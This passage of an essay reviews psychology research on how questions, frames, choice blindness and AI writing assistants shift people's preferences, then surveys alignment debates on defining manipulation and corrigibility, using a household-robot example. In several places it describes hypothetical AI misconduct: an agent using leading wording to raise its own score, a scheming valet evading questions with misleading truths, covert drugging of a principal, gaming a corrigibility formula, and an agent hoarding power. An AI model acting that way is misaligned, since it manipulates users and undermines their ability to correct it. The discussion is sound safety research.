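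Wood and colleagues pooled 116 tests of the effect, with almost 55,000 participants, and found an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would have done something anyway, an effect of this size raises the share to about 60%. However, journals are more likely to publish striking results, so Wood and colleagues also adjusted for 18 studies that seemed to be missing. This lowered the average to 0.15, which would raise the share from half to about 56%. Before the adjustment, the average was 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 outside them. Questions about risky or undesirable acts had no reliable effect.

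*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller effect in randomised trials about health. The average over 43 trials was 0.06, enough to raise a rate of 50% to about 52%. Six of the trials had plans registered in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. Those six showed no effect (−0.02), while the other 37 averaged 0.09. But trials that scored well on the reviewers' broader measure of bias still averaged 0.07, and Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but small and inconsistent. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, had already judged the case for using the effect in public health to be limited.

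On this evidence, Cora needn't worry much that one plain question about the garden will lead Prince to dig it up. Even when a question does affect behavior, it may do so by bringing to mind an attitude the person already has, making them more likely to act on it, rather than by creating a new preference. However, Wood and colleagues found only slight support for this explanation and little for its main rivals.

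### Wording, order and displayed answers

The wording of a question seems to matter less for the question-behaviour effect than one might expect. Asking people to predict whether they would do something had an average effect of 0.29, and asking whether they intended to do it had one of 0.12, but the difference was not significant. Across all 116 tests, questions that should have been easier to picture had smaller effects. One earlier experiment had suggested the opposite, because people who dislike fatty food responded more to a question about avoiding it than to one about eating it, perhaps because avoiding it is easier for them to picture.

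The evidence that wording changes the answer itself is much better. A *frame* is a feature of a choice's presentation, such as wording or order, that doesn't alter the options. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One had a certain result, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Among people told that the certain option would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 people would die. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found the same effect at about half the original size.

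The preference people express also depends on the kind of answer they have to give. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a poor chance of a large one. Many chose the first but put a higher price on the second. Similarly, Prince might pick the plain sofa when Cora asks which one he'd like, but name a higher price for the grand one when she asks how much he would pay for each.

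A *default* is the option people get if they do nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who would donate was 42% when they had to opt in, 79% when there was no default, and 82% when they had to opt out. Cora sets a default when she says, "I'll clear the shelves this afternoon unless you'd rather I didn't."

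Defaults are one kind of nudge, and the average effect of nudges is much less certain than it once seemed. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) analysed the same data and estimated 0.04. That average covers many different techniques, and some of them may still work well.

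The evidence on *anchors*, numbers that pull people's later estimates towards them, is also mixed. In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price before bidding on ordinary goods, and those with high digits bid considerably more. "On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments" (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports only very weak effects in similar experiments. It is therefore hard to say how much Prince's budget would rise if Cora began by mentioning an expensive sofa.

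People may not know that a frame has affected them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to judge four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They cited differences between the stockings that didn't exist. If Cora lays out four pictures of living rooms in a row, asking Prince why he picked the last one may not tell her whether the order influenced him.

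An AI system can also influence people by showing them its answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people looked at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more happy or more sad. They then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They switched about 33% of the time when the system disagreed with them, and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

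That task had a right answer, so it could make sense to defer to a system that might be better at it. That reason is weaker in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, where people chose personality traits for men and women while an AI recommender made suggestions. People's choices became more stereotyped when the suggestions followed stereotypes, and the pattern reversed when the suggestions went against them. Neither experiment was about personal taste, though. Prince might defer less about his own living room than about strangers' faces, or he might defer more if he thinks Cora knows about interiors and he doesn't.

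### Defending answers one never gave

If Cora suggests an interpretation and Prince agrees to it, he may come to want it because he agreed. Kanwal and Tran draw on psychological research suggesting that people come to value what they have chosen. In a common design for that research, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up, but Chen and Risen (2010), in *How choice affects and reflects preferences*, pointed out that this could happen without any change in preference. The first ratings are imprecise, so the choice may just reveal which item the person liked better all along.

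*Choice blindness* experiments avoid this problem by telling people they chose something they had actually rejected. If they then like it more, the supposed choice can't have revealed a preference they already had. In the original study, Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often explained why they preferred a face they had turned down.

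*Lifting the Veil of Morality* extended the method to moral opinions. People noticed more of the changes, but still no more than about half. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) then tried it on voters shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. Participants said how they meant to vote and filled in a survey on 12 issues that divided the left from the right. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second survey that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. These participants then had to explain some of the altered answers.

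Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, usually saying that they had misread the question. When the experimenter added up the score, 92% accepted a total that put them on the opposite side. Their voting intentions then moved towards the false score by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a group whose answers had not been altered. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were willing to consider switching sides, but this is a generous count because it includes 18% who were undecided at the start. About 10% switched sides, and 19% went from a definite choice to undecided.

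The shift in voting intentions did not replicate in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the method for the country's 2015 presidential election. Trained magicians switched the surveys of 56 people in Buenos Aires, who noticed 40% of the altered answers they discussed. None of those who had meant to vote for a candidate changed their minds. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, participants noticed 45% of the alterations. Of the people with altered answers, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, but the difference wasn't significant.

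Argentina's election was highly polarised, and some participants said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party or that the questions hadn't touched on their beliefs. The finding that people often overlook changes to their answers therefore looks fairly well supported, but the effect on a larger commitment seems to depend on how firmly they hold it. Prince may have no commitment that would stop him from accepting "books by colour" as his own idea.

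Participants in Argentina also reported less confidence in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. So people may doubt an answer without objecting to it, and an agent that only checks for objections would miss those doubts.

Wu tried the same trick on a task that companies use to train AI systems. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written replies, picked the better one and explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed them the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it. Participants didn't report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had picked a reply that correctly linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

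This suggests that asking people to confirm or explain a recorded preference is a poor way to check it. It doesn't mean that 91% of such ratings are wrong, since nobody swaps the answers in ordinary use. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, or said in a later questionnaire that something had seemed odd, but most of them hadn't objected at the time.

An AI system could cause the same kind of mistake without anyone intending it. Suppose Cora wrongly noted last month that Prince wants his floors clear, and she now tells him, "You said you wanted the floors clear, so I'll start there." He may take her word for it. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had failed to spot altered answers later misremembered 68% of them in the direction of the alteration. They later reported 19% of unaltered answers differently. If Prince later tries to check what he said, he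 may remember it the way Cora recorded it.

These experiments are weaker evidence about an honest proposal, such as "I think you want the floors clear. Is that right?" Prince knows that this idea is Cora's, whereas choice blindness depends on hiding where the answer came from. Studies of AI writing assistants are more relevant to proposals that people know aren't their own.

### Suggestions from writing assistants

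An assistant that suggests how to continue a sentence may be supplying words for an opinion the writer is still forming. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

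People whose writing assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for that side in any given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The effect on survey answers was much smaller than the effect on the writing, but it was significant whichever side the assistant favoured.

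Laziness doesn't fully explain the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned towards the assistant's side in their writing, though less than those who rushed. Few participants noticed the bias. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 30% of participants when the assistant argued against their view, but to only 10% when it agreed with them.

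Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant changed people's views mainly through its arguments, because the posts favored its position from the first sentence instead of shifting towards it gradually. One explanation they suggest is that people without a firm opinion partly infer what they think from what they have written. If so, approving a sentence that says he likes open shelves might lead Prince to conclude that he does.

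The researchers chose a strong slant and a topic on which they expected few entrenched views, so an ordinary assistant could have a smaller effect. They asked participants about their earlier opinions only at the end, to avoid committing them to a position before they wrote. The evidence that opinions changed therefore comes from comparing groups. Random assignment makes this reasonable, but the comparison gives little information about which participants changed their minds.

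Later work has found similar effects on other topics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* is an early version of a paper that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people, a survey after the task found that participants' opinions had again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, so this is stronger evidence than most of the question-behaviour studies offer. The topics included the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions and standardised tests in education, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People often already have opinions on these, so the effect isn't limited to subjects they have never thought about.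 The researchers tried two ways to reduce the shift, and neither worked.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how suggestions can lead writers to form opinions by asking whether they agree with the suggestion instead of asking themselves what they think. Cora's "I take it you want the clutter gone" could have the same effect on Prince. He can still reject it, but he may stop there and never think of hanging his grandmother's paintings.

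People may feel that an assistant's words express their opinion better than their own do. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI-written version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. They had already finished their own paragraphs, so they weren't choosing the AI version just to save effort.

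The assistant may have found words for something people already thought but couldn't express, as a good proposed interpretation should. Or people may have adopted the assistant's opinion and then mistaken it for their own. Prince would sound equally sincere in both cases.

### How long the effects last

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people keep an opinion they have wrongly accepted as their own. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people rated their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four answers with each participant, including two that the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out their position, while the other half also had to give reasons for it. Everyone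 could correct an answer at any time.

Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers on the opposite side minutes later | 73% | 67% |
| Accepted answers on the opposite side a week later | 41% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers on the opposite side a week later | 12% | 17% |

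These percentages somewhat exaggerate the effect of the alteration. People were more likely to accept a false answer if they weren't confident in their original one, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. A fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, even those that people corrected, because the software randomly chose which statements to alter. On a 100-point scale, the alteration moved opinions by about 12 or 13 points within minutes. After a week, about 5 points remained in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

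Strandberg and colleagues also report that giving reasons made the change in opinion larger, by about 10 points among the false answers people accepted, and this extra movement showed no sign of fading over the week. But people who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more of the false answers. Across all the false answers, corrected or accepted, giving reasons made a difference of only about 3 points, which wasn't significant in either experiment. So asking Prince to explain a preference might help him notice that it isn't his, but if he doesn't notice, explaining it may make him hold it more firmly.

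Other attempts to find lasting changes have had mixed results. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya and colleagues found that false feedback changed people's preferences for faces at first but not a week later. Sharot and colleagues (2012) led people to believe that they had made subliminal choices between holiday destinations, and still found an effect on their ratings of the destinations two to three years later. Hall and colleagues did no comparable follow-up with their voters, because they explained the trick straight after the experiment. *Depolarizing American voters* used false feedback to make Americans see themselves as more open to both candidates, and claims only that this worked "at least momentarily".

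Some studies of the question-behaviour effect followed people for longer. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites one in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later. But Wood and colleagues generally found smaller effects after longer intervals. Miles and colleagues counted six trials as registered in advance. Five of them ran for three to six months, and the six together showed no effect. These studies measured behaviour, so even a lasting effect wouldn't show that people had come to want something different.

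The evidence on the techniques Cora would use most comes from single sessions. Zheng and colleagues measured what people did with an answer soon after the clarifying questions. The experiments with frames, anchors and displayed AI answers recorded an immediate choice or judgement, and the surveys on writing assistants came at the end of the writing task. These studies don't show whether Prince would still want bare floors a month after agreeing to them, especially if he had spent that month living with them.

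## What it means to forbid manipulation

Questions, suggestions and even the order of four pictures can shift what people say they want, so Cora will probably influence Prince whenever she helps him decide. If her designers tell her not to manipulate him, they have to say which kinds of influence they mean. They could forbid certain methods, certain motives, or certain effects on what he ends up wanting.

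### The valet and the billionaire

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is about to write a will dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to look through while he decides. He won't have time to see every photo, so the valet could change who inherits by putting a few good or bad pictures of one grandnephew on top. That would clearly be manipulation. Bringing a representative selection would be much better, and asking the billionaire what he wants to judge his grandnephews on, then choosing relevant pictures, would be better still.

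This works as long as the billionaire knows his own criteria and states them. Suppose he says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery and would admit it after a little coaxing. It isn't obvious whether the valet should coax him, or whether he should choose pictures with flattery in mind if the coaxing fails. Perhaps only a manipulative conversation would get the billionaire to admit it.

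Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and partly knows it. He wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he underestimates his decline and misremembers his prime. If the valet's job is to keep his employer in control, he needs to know whether "his employer" means the billionaire as he is now, as he used to be, or as he believes he used to be.

In the hardest version of the case, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him and then help him pick. The valet could dwell on administrative costs, tell moving stories, or steer him towards health, animals or economic development. All of these lessons fit the billionaire's vague ideas, but they could lead him to very different charities. The valet can't just ask for the billionaire's criteria and follow them, because the billionaire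 is asking him to supply them.

"Make the house look nice" can be like either request. If Prince has a taste he hasn't mentioned, Cora can ask about it. If he has none, she is in the same position as the valet teaching his employer about charity.

### Why a list of banned methods isn't enough

The valet mustn't trick, threaten or emotionally abuse his employer, or feed him slanted information. These rules are fairly easy to state. Armstrong thinks an AI system could plausibly learn from examples to avoid such techniques, and AI developers write rules of this kind for their models.

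He objects that a list of forbidden techniques achieves little if the agent can lead the person to the same conclusion by more agreeable means. If an agent could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation, any such list would be incomplete unless it also forbade pleasant conversation.

How much this matters depends on how persuasive agents are. The opinionated writing assistants shifted some people's views of social media, which is worrying, but they were far from able to convince anyone of anything. A ban on lies and threats takes away some of the most effective tools of an agent this limited. As agents become more persuasive, the ban protects people less, even if the agents follow every rule on the list.

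Armstrong concludes that one has to define corrigibility by its outcome, comparing what the agent has led the person to do, believe or value with an idealised version of what they should have ended up with. But the agent can make that comparison only if it has worked out the person's true values. He allows for some shortcuts: the agent might aim for a range of acceptable outcomes, or it might know that the person should value whatever is in a certain safe without knowing what the safe contains. It would still have to do almost all the work of establishing human values, and Armstrong asks why it shouldn't then just pursue them.

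This conclusion applies to what he calls strong corrigibility, which must still work when an agent is powerful and its decisions have effects far into the future. He thinks weaker versions could help people build safe AI along the way, for instance by making an agent's answers accurate or making it indifferent to some of the ways it could manipulate people. At best, he says, such techniques turn the manipulation into a random walk, in which the person's values still drift, but not towards anything the agent was aiming for.

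### Asking the agent what it is trying to do

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose work had prompted Armstrong's post, replied in the comments that one can judge an agent by what it is trying to achieve, instead of by its surface behaviour or its long-term results. He wouldn't want his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, whether or not the conversation was pleasant.

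Christiano's test is to ask the agent, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it says it is trying to get him to believe something, he can say he doesn't want that, and it will stop. If it lies, he can ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. An agent that still hides its purpose has to construct an elaborate set of lies, which is a much more blatant failure than a slanted conversation. Christiano hopes this leaves no ambiguous cases, because the agent either answers honestly and accepts correction or works hard to deceive. He thinks the test could serve as a definition even if people seldom carried it out.

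Suppose Prince tries this on the version of Cora who wants a high score and has just asked, "Shall I get rid of all this mess for you?" If she were honest, she would answer that this wording makes him twice as likely to choose tidying, which is the job she does best. If she gives some other reason, he can ask whether she would have used the same words if renovating had been easier for her. This is close to Ward and colleagues' proposed test for intention, except that Prince puts it to the agent as a question.

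Rohin Shah defended a similar view in the same discussion. He thinks of corrigibility as wanting to help people and understanding that this includes explaining one's real reasoning, and that one may be wrong about what they value. On this view, almost any of the valet's lessons about charity is acceptable if he has no ulterior motive. He is corrigible if he stresses administrative costs because he has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not if he does so because they make charities easier for him to compare. Ideally, Shah adds, the valet would list all the ways he could convince the billionaire and ask which of them the billionaire would endorse.

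Shah's standard improves on a list of techniques because it distinguishes between two valets who say exactly the same words with different motives. But an honest valet can't use it to decide which lesson to give. Of two valets with equally good motives, one could send the money to a hospital and the other to a donkey sanctuary, and both would meet the standard. Shah also admits that nobody has a good definition of an AI system's motivation or a good way to test for a bad one, though he thinks these problems are tractable.

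Armstrong thought Christiano's version was better than any he had seen, but that it didn't help much when the agent had to determine the person's preferences, as in the charity case. He also objected that it relied heavily on the agent's answers being informative, and true answers can easily mislead. Armstrong points out that a scheming valet, if asked what he is trying to achieve, could say without lying, "Allow you to write your will to the best of your abilities."

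Follow-up questions would sometimes expose the scheming valet, but the billionaire would need to know what to ask. Armstrong was more hopeful about this part of the problem and thought researchers might find a way to train an agent to answer accurately.

### An honest agent with a mistaken view

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, raised a problem that would remain even if every answer were honest and informative. His imagined AI tells Christiano that, on its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably ought to value something he currently doesn't, and it offers to go through the main arguments for and against. The AI is sincere, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight. Its effort to make the arguments easy to understand also happens to make them very convincing. Christiano could ask as many questions as he liked,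 get only honest answers, and still end up with the wrong values.

In another discussion of corrigibility, a commenter imagined an AI whose user asks it to help him survive. The AI converts him to a religion because a congregation would support him, and the AI's overseer regards this as education. Nobody in the story is scheming, but many people would say the AI manipulated its user.

Dai's example also shows why it matters which version of the user the agent answers to. Christiano had argued that corrigibility is a *basin of attraction*, meaning that a roughly corrigible agent helps its user find and correct its remaining flaws, and so becomes more corrigible. Dai pointed out that if the agent answers to the user as he was at the beginning, nothing pulls it back once it has convinced him of something false. If it answers to the user as he is now, there may be a pull, but toward his current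 views, which the agent can change.

Christiano said the agent should definitely answer to the current user. He accepted that the agent, the user and everything else in the world can change the user's values, but he wanted the agent to influence them only in the way the user wants. People would then be no worse off than if they had reflected without the agent. They might still reach the wrong moral conclusion, but they might also do that without the agent, and a careful agent would avoid irreversible commitments in the meantime.

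Dai replied that a small error in the agent's idea of how the user wants his values to change could grow into a large one, and that users may have little idea how they want their values to change, in which case the result depends largely on what the agent tends to do. The second point applies to Prince. If he has never thought about how he'd like his taste to develop, Cora can't find out by asking him.

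By the end, Christiano and Dai agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve these problems and that they are worth listing separately. They disagreed about how serious the problems are. Christiano thought that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and declining religion may have changed people's values over the past few centuries more than AI will, and that nobody endorsed those changes either. Dai expected that superintelligent AI would eventually mediate most conversations between people, which no earlier technology has done.

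Dai seems to be right in the narrower argument. Christiano's test can detect an agent that wants to mislead its user, but not one that is sincerely wrong. So a ban on bad motives is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that the user's values will develop well.

### An agent that doesn't mind what people decide

A stricter rule about motives would forbid the agent to aim at any particular effect on what a person wants. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modelled on the human brain, considers this idea in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. The agent would provide relevant information and have no stake in what the person then decided. Byrnes thinks this rule fits people's intuitions about manipulation well.

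He rejects it because such an agent would be a poor teacher. He wants AI to discover important and surprising things and explain them to people. A good explainer notices where someone is confused and looks for a clearer explanation, so an AI that explains well has to care what that person ends up believing. What people believe affects what they want, so an agent that tries hard to improve someone's beliefs is also, to some extent, steering their desires.

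This difficulty looks manageable for most of Cora's work. If Prince has to choose between oil and wax for the floorboards, she can make sure he knows that one needs renewing more often without minding which he picks. It would be harder if she were teaching him what makes a room beautiful, because understanding the lesson may be much the same as acquiring the taste.

Byrnes also doubts that a sincere wish not to manipulate would restrain an agent much. People who become good at changing what others want usually use the skill freely and call it counsel, inspiration or leadership. He notes that the famous book *How to Win Friends and Influence People* doesn't mention manipulation in its title. An agent with the same habit could answer Christiano's question by sincerely saying that it was giving helpful advice.

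### Harms's measure of power

If neither methods nor motives settle what counts as manipulation, designers can look at the effect on the principal. In 2024 Harms tried to do this with a formula for a corrigibility-only agent. The formula was meant to make precise the goal that Potham and Harms later described as empowering the agent's principals to "guide, correct, and control" it. Harms thinks of manipulation as roughly the opposite of empowerment. On this view, it includes physically blocking someone's way, lying to them, and using true statements to distract them from something they would otherwise have thought about.

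He begins by defining a person's power over some part of the world, such as what they eat or how their living room looks:

power(x) = E[ v(d) ] − E[ v(d′) ]

- x is the person's environment, which includes how the agent behaves.
- v is a set of values the person might have, and v(d) is how good the result d is according to v.
- v′ is another set of values. Both v and v′ come at random from a fixed distribution, Q.
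- d is the result when the person acts on v.
- d′ is the result when the person acts on v′ instead.

E is the average over these possibilities. The formula evaluates both results using v, so it measures how much better things turn out for people when their actions reflect what they actually want. However, in both cases, anything that responds to the person's values other than through their actions, such as a servant reading their face, responds to v′.

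Harms illustrates this with a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two dishes at random, her dinners are worth 44.5 on average. They would be worth 13.3 if her orders came from random values, and the difference, about 31, is her power. If her servants always bring what she orders, her power rises to about 57. If they ignore her orders, read her face and always bring her favourite, her power is zero, because she gets pizza every night whatever she does.

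Clarifying questions do well by this measure. Suppose Prince scores 1 if he gets the job he wants and 0 if he doesn't, and Q makes tidying and renovating equally likely. As before, he answers the even-handed question truthfully, but when he wants renovation, he answers "tidy" to the leading question two times in three. Cora always does what he says.

| What Cora does | Average result when he acts on his own values | Average result when he acts on random values | Prince's power |
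|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies without asking | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Asks the leading question | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Asks the even-handed question | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These figures don't depend on how likely Cora thinks it is that Prince wants tidying. Even if she were 99% sure, tidying at once would give him no power, because he would get the same result if he wanted something else. An agent that maximised his expected satisfaction would stop asking once it was sure enough, but one that maximised his power would want his words to make a difference in the unlikely cases too. Harms notes that such an agent has a reason to give people a way to put their values into words and to encourage them to use it.

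Harms had another reason for using Q instead of the actual probabilities of the person's values. If Prince were certain to want tidying, v and v′ would always be the same, and the formula would give him no power however faithfully Cora obeyed him. Cora could then increase his power by making his values less predictable, which Harms calls "a really bad idea". The designers fix Q in advance, with more weight on simpler values, so Cora gains nothing by making Prince's values less predictable.

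### Protecting the principal's values

Power alone doesn't rule out brainwashing. If Cora could make Prince more powerful by replacing his values with others, the formula so far would favour doing it. Harms therefore adds a second factor:

empowerment(π) = expected power under π − expected power under π₀

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) )

Here π is the agent's policy and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, which serves much the same purpose as the inaction baseline in Carroll and colleagues' model. P(V | π) gives the probability of each set of values the principal might have if the agent follows π. This time the probabilities are the real ones, because the aim is to protect the values the principal actually has. The function sim measures how similar the two sets of probabilities are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical. Harms multiplies the two factors because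 he doesn't know how to weigh power against changes in values. A policy then has to do well on both to get a high score.

One function he suggests for sim is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that without Cora there's a 10% chance that Prince would come to want an open-plan house, and that asking about the wall raises it to 60%. The similarity is then about 0.47, so the question loses more than half of the credit it earns for empowering him. The loss is the same whether she persuades him with facts about the evening sun or shames him with pictures of the neighbours' extensions.

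### Prince's drinking

One of the stories Harms wrote before presenting the formula is a good test of it. Prince likes to get drunk on Friday nights. Cora thinks this is bad, because he can't correct her as well when he's drunk and he may eventually become ill or die. She could ignore it. She could suggest that he stop, and offer him a drug she has discovered that takes away the desire for alcohol. Or she could give him the drug without asking, and then either tell him or keep it secret.

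Cora expects that only drugging Prince would work, and that he would be glad of it afterwards. She decides against it because it isn't a straightforward way to empower him and might shift power from him to her. She makes the suggestion and explains her reasoning. Prince turns her down, as she predicted, and tells her to be even more wary of changing his values without his consent.

The formula's result matches her judgment. Suppose there's a 99% chance that he will keep wanting to drink if she does nothing, and a 1% chance if she drugs him. The similarity is about 0.01, so drugging him gets only about a hundredth of the credit it otherwise would for making him more able to correct her. An offer that he refuses leaves his values almost unchanged and gives him an option he didn't have, so it scores slightly better than ignoring the problem.

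But the formula gives the right result here only because Prince refuses the drug. It doesn't include his consent, which is what he cares about in the story. If Cora expected him to accept the drug gladly, offering it would change his values just as much as slipping it into his dinner, and the similarity would be just as low.

### Welcome lessons and unwelcome visitors

Harms acknowledged from the start that his comparison with doing nothing was too crude. It discourages an agent from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. He added that the agent might brainwash its principal to undo whatever the principal had learned because of the agent. He knew of no better formula and said somebody needed to find one. Byrnes thought Harms was understating the problem, since plain facts can also change what people want, though he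 later conceded that this criticism might be too harsh.

A reader pointed out that the formula would also stop an agent from defending its principal against other manipulators. Suppose a salesman will talk Prince into wanting a new kitchen unless Cora intervenes. If she warns Prince and he resists, his values will differ from what they would have been without her, so she loses credit for protecting his original values.

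Harms replied that the problem was even worse than that. The agent couldn't let its principal use a general-purpose defence the agent had built, such as a fortress, and in extreme cases it might manipulate him on behalf of the people who would otherwise have done so. Harms had also noticed that long inaction has odd consequences. If Cora stood idle for months, Prince would presumably get rid of her and buy another robot. If that robot would have talked him into white walls, the formula would reward Cora for doing so herself.

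He suggests comparing values over a much shorter time. He imagines an agent that has a tiny chance, every minute, of freezing for that minute. The agent would compare the principal's values with what they would be if it were frozen just now. Those are roughly the principal's present values, so the agent could build him a fortress if he asked for one, and warn him about the salesman.

The shorter comparison gives less protection against gradual change. Suppose that every Friday Cora makes a remark that reduces the chance of Prince wanting to drink by two percentage points. After 49 weeks she will have achieved as much as the drug, but no single remark reduces her credit by more than about 1.3%. Harms also wants the agent to care mainly about the principal's current power, which removes most of the agent's reason to plan such a campaign. The same gradual change could still happen as a side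 effect, much as Dai feared.

The reader's broader complaint was that corrigibility had seemed to offer a way to build safe AI without first understanding human values, but an agent evidently can't avoid manipulating people's values without understanding them. Harms conceded that his formula requires the machine to develop at least a rough understanding of its principal's values to avoid disrupting them. He still thinks it is an advantage that nobody has to supply that understanding in advance. Armstrong had made a quite similar argument in 2018, although he thought the agent would have to do nearly all the work of establishing human values, while Harms hopes that a rough idea will be enough.

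### The minus sign

In 2025 Harms announced a worse flaw, which he had found while working through a small example for another reader. The definition of power subtracts one number from another, so an agent can raise the result by increasing the first number, as he intended, or by reducing the second.

Suppose that Cora can tell what Prince wants without being told, and that she could wreck the house, which would score −10 whatever he wanted. Her policy is to do what he says if his words don't match his wishes, and to wreck the house if they do.

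In the formula's calculation for Prince acting on v, what Cora reads in his face reflects v′. Half the time v and v′ are the same, so she wrecks the house and he scores −10. Otherwise she obeys him and he scores 1, which makes the average −4.5. In the calculation for Prince acting on v′, his words and face always match, so he always scores −10. His power is therefore −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, eleven times what he gets from the even-handed question. In real life, Prince's words nearly always match his wishes, so the policy that scores best nearly always wrecks the house.

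Removing the subtracted term fixes this. Tidying without asking, the leading question and the even-handed question would then score 1/2, 2/3 and 1, which keeps their order, and the wrecking policy would score −4.5. But Harms found a new problem that is particularly bad when instructions are unclear. If the principal's words don't identify what he wants, the agent will have an incentive to serve whichever values are simplest or most typical. Most values are easier to satisfy with more resources, so the agent might accumulate power for itself until he makes himself clear, though it would at least have a reason to help him do so.

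Harms concluded that the formula should be kept only as a warning. He had told readers not to train an AI system on it, and nothing suggests that anyone did. But he reports that none of the researchers who read it had noticed the error either, which is a reason to be cautious about other formulas for manipulation.

He still believes in making corrigibility an agent's only goal, and would teach it with carefully chosen examples. For manipulation, he would start with a small set of familiar tasks, try to identify everything that counts as manipulation in them, and train the agent to be passive everywhere else until there was evidence that it could safely do more. This brings back something like a list of methods, but the agent is supposed to work out the idea behind the list. The reader who had complained about the formula worried that the examples would mix several people's ideas of manipulation,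 and that the agent would then learn one of them by chance.

### Whether an exact definition exists

Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no exact definition. He thinks people intuitively picture each person's free will as the ultimate, uncaused source of what they do. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. Byrnes considers this picture false, because everyone's wishes have causes, including their biology and what others have said to them. An agent that understood Prince very well would see all his wishes as results of such causes. Byrnes fears that it would then find no clear difference between causing a wish through manipulation and causing one through advice.

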